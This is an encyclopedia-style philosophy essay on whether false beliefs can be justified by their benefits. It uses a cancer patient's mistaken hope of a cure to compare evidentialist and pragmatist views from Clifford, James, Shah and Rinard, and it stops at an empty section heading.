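# Whether a false belief can be justified by its good effects

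## What it means to judge a belief by its effects

The ethics of belief is the branch of philosophy that asks what people ought to believe, and on what grounds. One of its long-running disputes is whether the good a false belief does can justify holding it or passing it on. For example, a patient named Smith has lung cancer that has spread, and he wrongly believes that his chemotherapy may well cure him. His doctor, Jones, knows that the outlook is poor. She also knows that Smith sleeps better and talks to his children more easily because of this belief, and she decides not to tell him just how poor his outlook is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* describes a doctor and patient with the same names in much the same position, as a possible instance of a duty to let someone keep a belief that the evidence does not support.

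Patients like Smith are common. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, surveyed 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread. The treatment can add weeks or months of life, but it does not cure. In the survey, 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal patients did not answer that a cure was "not at all likely". These figures include even people who said "a little likely" or "don't know", and some patients may have understood but preferred not to tell an interviewer. Still, the problem has lasted. Dong, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, start from the observation that most such patients understand their prognosis poorly.

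It is less certain that the mistake makes people feel better. Pérez-Cruz, San Martín and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients*, surveyed 201 people with incurable cancer in Chile. Almost half thought that their cancer was curable. Those who knew it was incurable showed more distress and depression, though not significantly more anxiety. Knowing the truth may have caused the distress, or distressed patients may have been more likely to seek out the truth. A survey taken at one time cannot show which, and some studies elsewhere have found the opposite association. In Smith's case, we will suppose that the benefit is real.

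### Three questions about one patient

Discussions of cases like Smith's often conflate three questions: whether Smith has reason to believe that he may be cured, whether Jones is permitted to cause that belief or leave it uncorrected, and whether the patient feeling better is a good measure of how well Jones has done her job.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pragmatic arguments distinguishes having reason to think a proposition true from having reason to get oneself to believe it. Comfort gives Smith no reason of the first kind, since a cure does not become likelier because the thought of it is pleasant. But if a pill could produce the belief, he might have good reason to take it. Some philosophers hold that the comfort gives Smith a reason only to cause himself to believe, or to wish that he did. Reisner (2016), in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, argues instead that benefits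 of this kind can be reasons for the belief itself. Reasons that come from the benefits of believing, and not from evidence of truth, are usually called practical reasons for belief.

Jones's conduct raises other considerations because it affects Smith, who has decisions to make and interests beyond his mood. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which cancer patients would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure but would refuse it if it would substantially lengthen their lives without curing them. A patient who wrongly believes he has that 1% chance may therefore consent to treatment he would otherwise refuse. It is also unclear what patients want from their doctors. *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*, a study of 90 patients, found that 87.6% wanted their oncologist to tell them their prognosis and 61.8% wanted the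 oncologist to look for ways to keep their hope up. The second group may include both patients who wanted the oncologist to speak more kindly and patients who wanted a softened prognosis.

Smith might have excellent reason to take the pill even though Jones has no right to slip it into his tea, so an answer about him does not settle the matter for her. The reverse can also happen. A parent who does not know whether a medical procedure will hurt may tell a small child that it won't, because people who expect pain tend to feel more of it. Perhaps the parent acts well, but the child's only evidence about the procedure is the parent's word, which here has no basis.

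In a survey by Weeks and colleagues, patients who gave their doctor a perfect score for communication had 1.9 times the odds of being wrong about a cure, compared with those who scored the doctor below 80 out of 100. The survey did not record what the doctors had said, so it cannot show that the highly rated ones misled anybody. Hopeful patients may simply rate their doctors more generously. Weeks and colleagues nevertheless conclude that oncologists who communicate honestly may risk lower ratings.

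Such a rating is a truth-independent standard, one that would give a belief the same score if the belief were false. Some of these standards are harmless. An anti-nausea drug works if the patient feels better, and nobody has to believe anything true for that to happen. Telling a patient his prognosis is different because part of the task is to inform him. One can think that Jones did right by Smith as a merciful exception and still not want a hospital to adopt a policy of grading its oncologists on how cheerful their patients are.

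### Belief, evidence and acceptance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something, in the standard sense, is to take it to be the case. People can do this without careful reflection, as when they believe that they have heads. Belief is only one attitude a person can have towards a proposition. Smith might doubt that he will recover, fear that he won't, or hope that he will. Hoping requires much less than believing. Wilson and VanderWeele (2024) point out in *Rational Optimism* that a person may hope for something he thinks unlikely.

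Evidence is information that bears on whether a proposition is true. Reisner reports a simple test adapted from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, on which a fact *f* is evidence for a proposition *p* when *p* is more probable given *f* than it would be without *f*:

P(*p* | *f*) > P(*p* | not *f*)

The details are in dispute, but the test works well enough for Smith's case. A scan that shows the cancer in his liver is evidence that he will die of it. The fact that he would be happier expecting to recover is not evidence that he will recover, unless happiness helps to heal him.

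Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* sets out the usual account, on which beliefs follow what a person takes to be the evidence more or less automatically. Smith cannot believe in a cure just because someone tells him that hope would do him good. He has to change his belief indirectly, perhaps by avoiding the survival statistics and spending time with optimists.

Acceptance, by contrast, he can choose. To accept a claim is to use it as a premise when deciding what to do and when acting, and Soter is interested in cases where the person does this without believing the claim. Soter's example is a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty but takes his innocence as a premise throughout the trial. Smith could similarly book a house by the sea for next summer and plan around it, though he has privately concluded that he will probably not live to see it. A patient who chats about next summer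 to cheer up his daughter while putting his will in order is only pretending, because none of his own decisions rest on the confidence he displays.

A false belief differs from one that goes beyond the evidence. Smith's belief about chemotherapy is false, and doctors have no real doubt about that. Had he believed instead that he would live another five years, he would have gone well beyond the evidence, but nobody could yet have said he was wrong. For this reason, D'Mello, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracts of the 39th Annual CAPO Conference*, propose that researchers speak of patients' "prognostic beliefs" rather than their "prognostic awareness", which implies that there is a knowable truth about survival. In Wilson and VanderWeele's terms, a belief can be epistemically irrational, meaning badly supported by the believer's evidence, and still come true.

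A false belief can also rest on good evidence, as when a laboratory mixes up two samples and tells a patient that his tumour is benign. His belief can be justified without appealing to its effects. The dispute is about beliefs that the evidence does not support, and a plainly false one like Smith's is the hardest to defend.

### The effects claimed for useful falsehoods

What good do such beliefs do? The claims made for them concern comfort, motivation and social cohesion.

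The benefit to Smith is comfort. The Scottish philosopher James Beattie claimed the same benefit for religion in 1770, when he accused David Hume of robbing the sick and the poor of their last consolation by attacking it. *The relationship between hope, medical expenditure and survival among advanced cancer patients* gives hope a similar role in serious illness, crediting it with better coping and greater satisfaction with life, but adds that it may make self-deception more likely. Even a bleak belief can bring comfort. Latham, in *Why False Beliefs Are Not Always Bad*, describes a depressed woman, Jane, who is convinced that nobody could love her. When her boyfriend surprises her with a thoughtful present, the conflict with her belief makes her anxious, so she decides that he bought it out of guilt. This is false, but it eases her anxiety. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, whose work Latham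 is explaining, would excuse such a distortion only if no available alternative brought the same benefit with less loss of knowledge. This demanding condition applies to Jones too, so before relying on Smith's false belief she would have to ask what else might let him sleep.

A belief motivates by changing what the believer does. For example, an athlete who expects to win against the odds may run faster. Psychologists use the term "positive illusions" for unrealistically favourable views of oneself, one's control over events or one's future. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* gives the example of a driver who underestimates the chance of ever being in a car accident. The illusion comforts the driver but prompts hardly any useful effort, so the same belief can be good for one purpose and useless or dangerous for another.

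When a belief promotes social cohesion, much of the benefit goes to people other than the believer. Cleanthes, a character in Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, holds that even a corrupted religion is better than none, because belief in an afterlife keeps people moral. His argument doesn't depend on whether there is an afterlife. An efficient myth is a story that reliably produces a wanted feeling or conduct in those who believe it, whether or not it is true. Smith's cure and Cleanthes's afterlife both fit this definition.

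In some arguments from benefits, however, the benefit depends on the belief being true. In Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, the believer receives that reward only if God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pragmatic arguments calls such arguments truth-dependent. Smith's comfort is truth-independent because his belief comforts him now, whether or not he dies in the spring.

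Some beliefs help to make themselves true. *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge* compares two kinds of lottery. Confidence doesn't affect a throw of the dice, but in a courtship, a negotiation or an exam, a pessimist invests less and gives up sooner, so expecting to do well can alter the result. In a purer example from Reisner, a machine scans your brain for your belief about which number it will display next. If you believe in a positive number *n*, it displays *n*/2 + 1; otherwise it displays *n*/2 − 1. If you believe 28, it displays 15 and you are wrong, but if you believe 2 or −2, it displays the number you believed. If someone offered you a prize for believing −2, you could win it without believing anything false, and you would know this, since you know how the machine works.

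Cases like this should be kept separate from Smith's, because in them a belief's effects bear on whether it is true. They show that a benefit can sometimes decide between two beliefs that would both be correct, but not that it can make up for falsehood. Most real cases are also less clear-cut than the machine. A woman who is about to have a boil lanced persuades herself that it will be painless, and it hurts less as a result, but it may still hurt. If confidence raised a patient's chance of recovery from 5% to 10%, his confidence would be some evidence that he will recover, but far too little to support a firm expectation of recovery. Wilson and VanderWeele give the example of a climber who expects to reach the top of Everest without supplies because he is going to try very hard. His effort would improve his chances, but not enough to justify that expectation.

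### Utilitarianism and the four positions

Classical utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone's happiness equally. John Stuart Mill wrote that "actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". Getting oneself or somebody else to believe something is an action, so the doctrine applies to it. Jones would have to add up Smith's peace of mind, the side effects of treatment he might have refused, the farewells he may put off, and the trust of other patients if they find out. He would not count the truth of Smith's belief separately. Utilitarianism therefore seems to give truth no value of its own, unlike veritism, which Rebus Community's *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue* describes as the view that true belief is the fundamental good in matters of knowledge. Truth can still matter a great deal as a means, since,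 as Reisner observes, true beliefs are usually advantageous and keep people from walking into walls. A utilitarian who counted knowledge as part of a good life could also give truth some weight directly. Mill himself called it "irrational" to believe something because it consoles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes as odd for a man who judged actions by happiness. But his objection may be partly utilitarian, because he added that allowing belief for the sake of consolation would license half the mischievous illusions in history, and that is a harmful effect.

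Philosophers hold four positions on cases like Smith's. Evidentialists, of whom the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford is the best known, hold that only evidence for a proposition can be a reason to believe it. Pragmatists about belief, who look back to William James, hold that the good effects of believing can also be reasons. In a tradition that begins with Plato's founding myth for his ideal city, those in authority may spread a falsehood for the good of the people who are to believe it. Others reply that acceptance or hope can provide the benefit without the false belief. These philosophers disagree about whether a benefit can be a reason to believe, what one person may do to another's beliefs without telling them, and whether the comfort depends on believing. They also disagree about facts, chiefly how much good comfortable illusions do and whom they harm.

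## The view that only evidence can justify a belief

Evidentialists hold that Smith's sleeping better gives him no reason at all to expect a cure, rather than a weak reason that the scan of his liver outweighs. They would say the same if the comfort were ten times as great. Clifford defended a similar view on moral grounds, arguing that it is wrong to believe without enough evidence. Most recent evidentialists argue instead from what belief is.

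### The shipowner

Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) begins with a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs, and he has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy. The doubts make him unhappy, and an overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that the ship has come through many storms, trusts Providence to look after so many families, and stops suspecting the builders of dishonesty. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

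Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. The owner sincerely believed the ship was safe, but this is no defence, because he had "no right to believe" it on the evidence he had. He had stifled his doubts instead of looking into them. Clifford then changes the ending, so that the ship is sound and makes this voyage and many others safely. He says this reduces the owner's guilt "not one jot", because what counts is how he came by his belief, not whether it was true. The man is merely "not found out". *The Will to Believe*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, compares him to a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

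In this second version, the owner's belief is true, he is untroubled, and his passengers are safe. Anyone who judged beliefs only by how things turned out would have to acquit him, but someone who also counted the risks he took would not have to.

Clifford blames the owner for believing the ship was safe as well as for sending her out uninspected. He grants that a man with a fixed conviction can still choose whether to act on it, so the owner could have felt certain and still had her examined. But he thinks that someone who is already convinced, or who wants to be, cannot inspect a ship as fairly as someone in real doubt. He also denies that any belief stays idle or private, because one that guides no action today will influence later actions, and other people pick it up in conversation. He concludes that believing anything without sufficient evidence is "wrong always, everywhere, and for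 anyone". He applies this even to a man too busy to study the arguments, who he says "should have no time to believe".

Clifford still allows people to act on probabilities too low to justify belief, partly because acting is often how they get better evidence. Smith could try a drug with a one-in-twenty chance of helping him without believing that it will help.

Still, the shipowner's case alone does not justify a rule for everyone. The owner's belief saved him money and endangered passengers who had no say, whereas Smith's belief mostly endangers Smith. To condemn Smith too, Clifford relies on the claims that every belief affects other people and that credulity spreads, both of which are about what beliefs lead to. *James, Clifford, and the Scientific Conscience* finds it ironic that Clifford was more sensitive to the consequences of belief than James, the famous pragmatist. But consequences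 vary, and if a dying man's false hope in his last week changes nobody else's habits, Clifford has little argument against it, although his principle allows no exceptions. In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Shah (2006) writes that James effectively rebutted Clifford with cases in which a belief that went beyond the evidence did no moral harm, or did some good.

The Princeton notes also raise the objection that Clifford's principle violates itself, since it looks like an article of faith. This objection seems less serious, because it succeeds only if argument can never support a moral claim, and Clifford does argue for his principle.

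### Why a reward does not persuade

If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat, you might wish you could, but the offer would not convince you. The example comes from the philosopher Richard Foley, and much of the later case for evidentialism is an attempt to explain why such offers fail.

Bernard Williams argued that believing at will is impossible because of what a belief is, whereas people cannot blush at will only because of how human bodies work. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard course handout, quotes and reconstructs his argument. If I could acquire a belief at will, I could acquire it whether or not it was true, and I would know this. But to regard a state of mind as my belief is to regard it as representing how things are, and I could not do that while knowing that I had acquired it without regard to its truth. If Smith decided at breakfast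 to believe that he would recover and asked himself at lunch why he believed it, he would have to answer "because I decided to", which would undermine the belief.

The argument has gaps, and the handout points out several. Williams assumes that anyone with this power would have to know she had it, but it is not obvious why. He also assumes that she could know that she had acquired a particular belief in this way. Yet people know that they forget things, even though nobody can know that she has forgotten a particular fact while she still does not remember it. Williams's defenders can reply that forgetting is not something one does. *Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015) discusses self-fulfilling beliefs. Someone who understood the brain-scanning machine described earlier would know that a belief in 2 and a belief in −2 would each be true once she had it. Perhaps she could pick one. Smith could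 not, because his cancer does not depend on his choice.

Even if Williams was right, it does not directly follow that benefits are not reasons for belief. Older evidentialists tried to draw that conclusion from the principle that nobody ought to believe what they cannot believe. Reisner's *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* argues that no sense of "can" makes their argument work. If it means "can at will", then nobody has a reason to believe anything, since beliefs based on evidence are not chosen at will either. If it means "can, given the person's psychology", then someone who cannot respond to evidence has no reason to respond to it. Evidentialists are unlikely to accept either result.

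Shah's argument begins from the way people make up their minds. To settle whether to believe that it is snowing, you look out of the window. The question whether to believe it gives way at once to the question whether it is snowing, a feature of deliberation that Shah calls transparency. Imagining is different, because you can decide to imagine snow without checking the weather. Shah combines transparency with a claim about reasons in general:

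1. A consideration is a reason for someone to believe a proposition only if it could move her towards believing it when she deliberates about whether to.
2. In such deliberation, only considerations that bear on the truth of the proposition can move her in this way.
3. Therefore, only considerations that bear on the truth of the proposition can be reasons to believe it.

Pragmatists could accept the second premise as a fact about human minds and deny that it has any further importance. If transparency were merely a human limitation, practical reasons for belief would be like reasons to try out for an NBA team, which Shah doesn't have because he lacks the ability, but which other people may have. Shah argues instead that transparency comes from the concept of belief, which contains the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks what to believe is already applying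 that standard. Wishes may still influence the answer, but only if the person does not acknowledge them. Shah rejects two other explanations. The first is that everyone wants true beliefs above all. A husband whose wife is having an affair may want to believe she is faithful whether or not she is, but when he asks himself whether to believe it, he too can only look at the signs. The second is that human beliefs respond only to evidence, which is false because wishful thinking is common.

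An example from Reisner shows the difference between requiring people to believe what is true and requiring them to believe what their evidence supports. A farmer has excellent evidence that soil, climate and care account for the growth of all his wheat, but in one field aliens with undetectable technology control the growth of every plant. If people ought to believe whatever is true, the farmer ought to believe in the aliens, even though he has no evidence of them. Evidentialists avoid this result by holding that he ought to follow his evidence, which is his only guide to the truth, even though it will sometimes mislead him.

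Most of the dispute over Shah's argument concerns the first premise. Foley agrees that the million dollars would not persuade you, but he thinks you would still have a good economic reason to believe, one that your psychology prevents you from following. Yamada, in *A New Argument for Evidentialism?*, objects that Shah begs the question against the pragmatist. *A new argument for pragmatism?* argues that the first premise causes trouble for evidentialists as well, and *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015) defends pragmatism partly by observing that attending to evidence usually serves our interests. Shah's description of deliberation is hard to fault. If Smith were told that optimism would do him good, he would still have to find something encouraging in his test results before he could become optimistic by thinking about it. But to show that this settles what counts as a reason, Shah needs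 a premise that his opponents do not share.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to cause belief

Philosophers often describe the million dollars as a reason of the wrong kind. *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (Lee 2024) recounts the standard example, in which an evil demon will exterminate the human race unless we admire him. The threat gives us good reason to try, but it doesn't make him admirable. Similarly, if the demon promises to cure Smith if Smith believes that the earth is flat, the promise counts in favour of Smith's having the belief but is not evidence that the earth is flat. A reason of the right kind to believe something counts in favour of its truth. Lee quotes Jonathan Way, who writes that incentives are no more reasons for an attitude than "fool's gold is gold".

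Thomas Kelly offers a case against the view that both evidence and usefulness can be genuine reasons for belief, which Logins (2022) discusses in *An Application of the Erotetic View*. An agnostic decides that she would be better off believing in God. She keeps company with believers, takes part in their rituals, and in time comes to believe. Then a despot who persecutes believers seizes power. She knows that believing now makes her worse off, but she goes on believing. Kelly argues that if her belief had been based on its usefulness, it should have weakened when it stopped being useful. The case is good evidence about what such beliefs are based on once people have them. A pragmatist could reply that people often fail to respond to good reasons, and that this may be another example.

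The agnostic did have a reason to try to make herself believe. Evidentialists usually concede this. If the dispute were about which beliefs to bring about, Shah writes, "the pragmatist would win hands down", since he knows of no compelling argument that truth is always more desirable than happiness or virtue. Shah imagines a man named Bob, who finds Pascal's Wager convincing and learns of a pill that would make him believe in God. Bob can reason from the benefits of belief to an intention to take the pill, but not to the conclusion that God exists. If he joins a church instead, he may absorb the belief by habit or come to find the evidence stronger, but in neither case does he infer that God exists from the benefits of believing it.

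Williams imagined a father whose son has almost certainly drowned at sea and who considers asking a hypnotist to make him believe that the boy is alive. If the father wants his son to be alive, the hypnotist can't help him. If he only wants relief from his misery, the plan makes sense, but Williams still called it "very deeply irrational" and expected most people to recoil from it, as many probably would. Williams's argument about believing at will doesn't support this verdict, because the father is not trying to believe at will. To show that the father should stay away from the hypnotist, Williams would need a claim about how to live that explains what is bad about living in error when the truth is unbearable.

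This concession applies to Jones, because talking to a patient and keeping quiet are both actions, and the benefits to Smith can be reasons for either. Suppose she had gone further and told him outright that the chemotherapy might well cure him. An oncologist's word is good evidence about chemotherapy, so Smith's belief in the cure could then match his evidence, and an evidentialist would not fault it even though it was false. Evidentialism would also give her no grounds for objecting to Jones's lie, because the doctrine concerns what Smith has reason to believe given his evidence, and the lie changes that evidence. The same is true of a ruler who supports his founding myth with forged documents.

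Anyone who thinks that Jones or the ruler acts wrongly therefore needs a separate moral argument. It might appeal to the decisions that Smith will make on false information, or to what a doctor owes a patient who trusts her. Clifford's essay contains the beginnings of such an argument. When he considers simple people brought up to fear doubt, he shifts the blame to whoever taught them, asking "Who hath made Israel to sin?" He also calls it sacrilege to hamper the inquiries of others. But these remarks come from his view that people share a duty to humanity to test what they believe, and Shah's account of deliberation does not imply such a duty.

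### One falsehood for many truths

A natural reason to follow the evidence is that doing so is how we gain truths and avoid errors. But a person can sometimes serve a goal better by compromising on one point, which raises the question of whether she may accept one falsehood to gain many truths.

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, adapts a case of Roderick Firth's in which a scientist, who is an atheist after long thought, needs a grant. The only organisation that will fund him gives money only to believers, and he is such a bad liar that he will get the grant only if he really believes in God. With the money he would make many discoveries and correct many of his errors. If beliefs are justified by how much they add to the stock of true beliefs and subtract from the stock of false ones, he seems to be justified in believing in God. Berker thinks he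 clearly would not be. Critics often object that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, because it allows a gain to some people to make up for a harm to another. Berker's parallel objection is that the evidence about God and the truths of science are separate matters, and that success with one cannot make up for failure with the other.

A defender of the truth goal might answer that only the truths one believes now should count, which would make the future discoveries irrelevant. Berker's second case gets round this. Three statements each seem very plausible, but they cannot all be true, and you have excellent evidence that exactly one is false. After a few frustrating minutes you give up and go back to believing all three. Score each true belief at 1 and each false belief at −*d*. With *n* statements, of which one is false, believing them all scores

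(*n* − 1) − *d*

while suspending judgment scores 0. For three statements, believing them all comes out ahead whenever *d* is less than 2. One could make falsehood count for more, but then a longer paradox has the same effect. If an error is five times as bad as a truth is good, seven statements still give a score of 1. Yet it seems unreasonable to go on believing every member of a set that one knows to be contradictory, with no idea which member is at fault.

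Wrenn, in *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology*, replies that we can treat truth as the goal and still judge beliefs by the processes that produced them rather than by their later effects. In Wrenn's simplified theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields truths more than half the time and is at least as reliable as any other process available for that question. In this version the scientist is a chemist named Carrie. If her need for money leads her to re-examine the arguments about God with an open mind, and they convince her, her belief may be justified. If she listens to evangelical radio because she knows that she tends to believe whatever enthusiastic people repeat to her, her belief is not justified. Her later discoveries in chemistry don't affect whether the belief is justified in either case.

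Wrenn finds the paradox less troubling. If you give 1,000 people a medical test that is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 results are correct is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. You would still believe each result. So it can be reasonable to hold a set of beliefs that almost certainly contains an error. On this account, the problem with the three statements is that each has only a two-in-three chance of being true. Berker, however, had already distinguished having general grounds to expect a mistake somewhere, as anyone who writes a long book does, from discovering that a few particular statements contradict one another.

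One case is still a problem for Wrenn. Whenever Debbie wonders whether a number is prime, a strange module in her mind makes her believe it is not, and also gives her 99 true beliefs about other numbers. At least 99% of the module's output is true, so her belief that 11 is not prime seems to count as justified. Wrenn proposes to measure a process's reliability only on the questions it is meant to answer. That is not quite enough, because most numbers are not prime, and always answering "not prime" is right for 83% of the numbers up to 1,000. Debbie's belief is unjustified because she has a better method available, which is to try dividing 11 by smaller numbers.

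Berker and Wrenn agree, then, that the discoveries a grant would pay for do not justify anyone in believing in God. If a gain in truth cannot justify the belief, a gain in comfort probably cannot either. But the scientist's concern for truth may still give him an excellent reason to get himself to believe. *An argument for moral evidentialism* (Weber 2024) offers terms for this difference. A sick scientist's belief may help her to survive and so to learn much more. Weber calls this instrumental justification, and reserves "evidential justification" for success in reaching truth and avoiding error now.

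### Recent challenges

Until recently, a clear majority of philosophers who study knowledge were evidentialists. Logins reports that this is no longer so, and that their dispute with the pragmatists has reached a stalemate, with both sides claiming that ordinary judgments about cases support them.

Lee's challenge is unusual because Lee agrees that there are no practical reasons for belief. Suppose John Doe has a 10% chance of surviving an illness, and believing that he will recover would raise it to 30%. He ought to promote his survival, so if making himself believe is the only way to do that, he ought, practically, to make himself believe. But at 30% the belief is still probably false, so rationality in matters of belief requires him not to hold it, and he can meet that requirement only by not bringing the belief about. Lee concludes that John faces two genuine and conflicting demands,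 and that there is no principled way to rank them. Dismissing John's reason to survive as the wrong kind of reason does not resolve the conflict, because it is the right kind of reason for doing something.

An evidentialist can accept that John ought not to hold the belief without concluding that he ought not to bring it about. On Shah's account, practical considerations settle whether he should bring it about, and they plainly favour doing so. John would then be right to give himself an irrational belief. This is consistent, but it means that evidentialism gives very little guidance to someone in his position, who mainly wants to know what to do.

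Friendship raises a different difficulty for evidentialism. In *Evidentialism, Transparency, and Commitments*, Piller (2016) discusses Sarah Stroud's suggestion that we treat the same evidence about a person's character differently when that person is our friend. He sets this suggestion against transparency. If a woman hears that her friend has cheated a colleague, she may look longer than a stranger would for an innocent explanation. An evidentialist can accept that, since loyalty may well be a reason to keep investigating. The challenge is serious only if she may also reach a kinder conclusion than a stranger who had looked just as hard. Logins notes that Stroud herself acknowledged that such beliefs often seem somewhat irrational.

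Logins proposes that both sides are partly right, because "reason" has two senses. A reason may be a premise from which someone could reason to a conclusion, or a fact that helps explain why she ought to do something. A fact can be a reason in the second sense without being one in the first. Suppose a building is on fire and the woman inside does not know it. The fact that it is on fire without her knowing helps explain why she ought to check the building. But she could never use that fact as a premise, because once she knew about the fire, it would no longer be true that she didn't. If this is right, the first premise of Shah's argument holds only for reasons in the first sense. Smith could not reason from his comfort to the conclusion that he will be cured, but his comfort might still help explain why he ought to believe it.

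## The view that good effects can justify a belief

Comfort might give Smith a reason to believe in a cure, but it will not convince him that one is coming. Anyone who advises him to believe therefore has to explain how he could come to do so. Blaise Pascal addresses this difficulty in the *Pensées* (1670), where he imagines a man who accepts the Wager and wants to believe in God but cannot. Pascal advises him to stop collecting proofs and to copy people who were once in the same position, and who gradually came to believe by taking holy water and having masses said as though they already did. The method would work about as well for a false belief like Smith's.

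### James's conditions

In his lecture *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James argues that Pascal overlooked the fact that a promise of infinite happiness, which any self-appointed prophet can make to his followers, has no effect on people who find the prophet's claims absurd. James therefore defends believing beyond the evidence only when the choice is live, forced and momentous, and when evidence cannot settle it.

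A choice is live if both sides have some appeal for the person choosing. It is forced if there is no third option. Choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because you can stay at home, but choosing between accepting a truth and going without it is. A choice is momentous if the stakes are high or the chance will not come again, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. James says that when a choice meets all these conditions, our "passional nature", meaning our hopes, fears and loyalties, has to decide it, and that otherwise we should wait. A physicist, for example, loses little by leaving a theory of X-rays undecided for another year.

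James accuses Clifford of caring too much about avoiding error and too little about missing the truth. Berker's scoring of the three contradictory statements, with 1 for a true belief, −*d* for a false one and 0 for suspending judgment, makes this disagreement more precise. Believing a proposition with probability *p* has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*)*d*

which is above zero when *p* is greater than *d*/(1 + *d*). Clifford in effect makes *d* enormous. James says that our errors are not "such awfully solemn things", and if *d* is less than 1, an even chance of being right is enough. This does not help Smith. If his chance of a cure is one in a hundred, believing in it scores above zero only if an error is less than a ninety-ninth as bad as a truth is good.

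James would not have told Smith to believe, because evidence settles whether chemotherapy cures lung cancer that has spread, so Smith's belief fails the last condition. James complains in the lecture that critics confuse his view with a schoolboy's definition of faith as believing "something that you know ain't true". His argument applies more naturally to a patient whose doctors cannot tell whether he will live another five years.

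James also describes beliefs that help to make themselves true. A man who will not be friendly until he has proof that others like him will probably never get it. A few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects to resist alone and be killed. If every passenger believed that the rest would resist with him, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. James concludes that "faith in a fact can help create the fact". Like the brain-scanning machine, these cases do not show that a false belief can be justified. Such faith can also go wrong, since a passenger who is the only one to have it will resist alone and be shot.

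### Treating beliefs like actions

Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, does not require James's conditions. She imagines that you are given a book of research on happiness and a machine with three buttons. One button takes you to a rainforest in Costa Rica, one plays a favourite CD, and one makes you believe in an afterlife, despite your strong evidence against one. According to the book, the rainforest, the music and the belief are all associated with happiness. It seems rational to visit the rainforest and listen to the music, but not to hold the belief. Rinard asks why belief should be an exception.

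Her principle, Equal Treatment, is that whatever determines what a person should do also determines, in the same way, what she should believe. The principle is compatible with different views about what people should do. If they should do whatever has the highest expected value, they should also have whichever beliefs have the highest expected value, and if they should do whatever best serves their ends, they should also have whichever beliefs best serve those ends.

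In *Equal treatment for belief*, Rinard (2018) uses "should" in the sense people use when making up their minds. Suppose you know that there is poison gas in either the city or the country, you cannot find out which, and the country is otherwise much more pleasant. In this sense, you should live in the country, even though the gas may be there.

Rinard argues that Equal Treatment can apply to belief even though people cannot believe at will, because an option need only be something that a person controls, directly or indirectly. You cannot join the American Philosophical Association just by willing it, for example, but membership is still an option for you because you can send in the forms. The post may lose them, but no kind of option is safe from interference. Sudden paralysis could stop you from filling in the forms, and a neuroscientist could stop you from even forming the intention.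 Some beliefs are options in this sense, because people can influence them by choosing their company, as Pascal advised, or by attending to only part of the evidence. Others are not. Someone looking straight at a chair cannot help believing that it is there, so Equal Treatment does not require her to stop believing it.

Under Equal Treatment, evidence has no automatic authority. Rinard thinks it usually matters anyway, because true beliefs are useful and evidence points towards them. Someone who wants to hear a talk does best with a true belief about when and where it is. Rinard compares a person who always follows the evidence to a singer who always sings on key. Singing on key is nearly always right, but not if a tyrant will torture the singer for it. One exception Rinard describes is a patient in terrible pain whose only relief is acupuncture. The treatment would stop working if she stopped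 believing that the needles clear blockages in the flow of energy through her body. Her evidence is against this belief, but on Rinard's view she should keep it.

Equal Treatment does not justify wishful thinking in general. A man may wish that he would sprout wings if he jumped off his roof, but believing this is likely to kill him. The view does imply that people may believe a contradiction if a powerful being offers everyone a life of bliss for doing so, and Rinard accepts this result.

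### A worked case

Suppose a woman's tests show early heart disease, and she would be happier believing that her heart is sound. The comfort is worth 10 units to her. There is a 0.2 chance that the belief will lead her to skip a treatment that she would otherwise have, and skipping it would cost her 30 units. The expected value of the belief is

10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4

so she does better with it than without it. If the chance of skipping the treatment is *q*, the value is 10 − 30*q*, which falls to zero when *q* is one third. Above that, she should not hold the belief. At 0.5, it costs her 5 units on average.

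The belief's falsehood counts against it only because she may skip treatment as a result. If her disease were untreatable, the belief would be just as false but worth the full 10 units. Even a belief with positive value may not be justified, since the principle selects the best option available. If a long talk with her cardiologist would bring her 6 units of calm at no risk, she should have the talk instead.

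Rinard applies the same reasoning to positive illusions, such as believing that one is a better driver or parent than most people. If such an illusion makes a person's life go better, that person has a reason to hold it. Psychologists disagree about whether these illusions do make people's lives go better, and Rinard leaves the question open.

A more basic difficulty is that the estimate of 0.2 is itself a belief. Under Equal Treatment, the woman should hold it only if holding it is useful, and a lower estimate would be more soothing. If she settles on 0.05, the belief about her heart seems to be worth 8.5 units. Rinard recognises a circle of this kind in one version of her view, where a belief is rational if it is rational to believe that no alternative would serve the person better. She accepts the circle and points out that the principle still rules out believing a proposition while also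 believing that one would be better off not believing it. But this only requires consistency, and the woman with the soothing estimate is consistent. Rinard could answer that such a low estimate is dangerous and therefore not useful, but the woman would need an accurate estimate to see that.

### Whether belief belongs with actions

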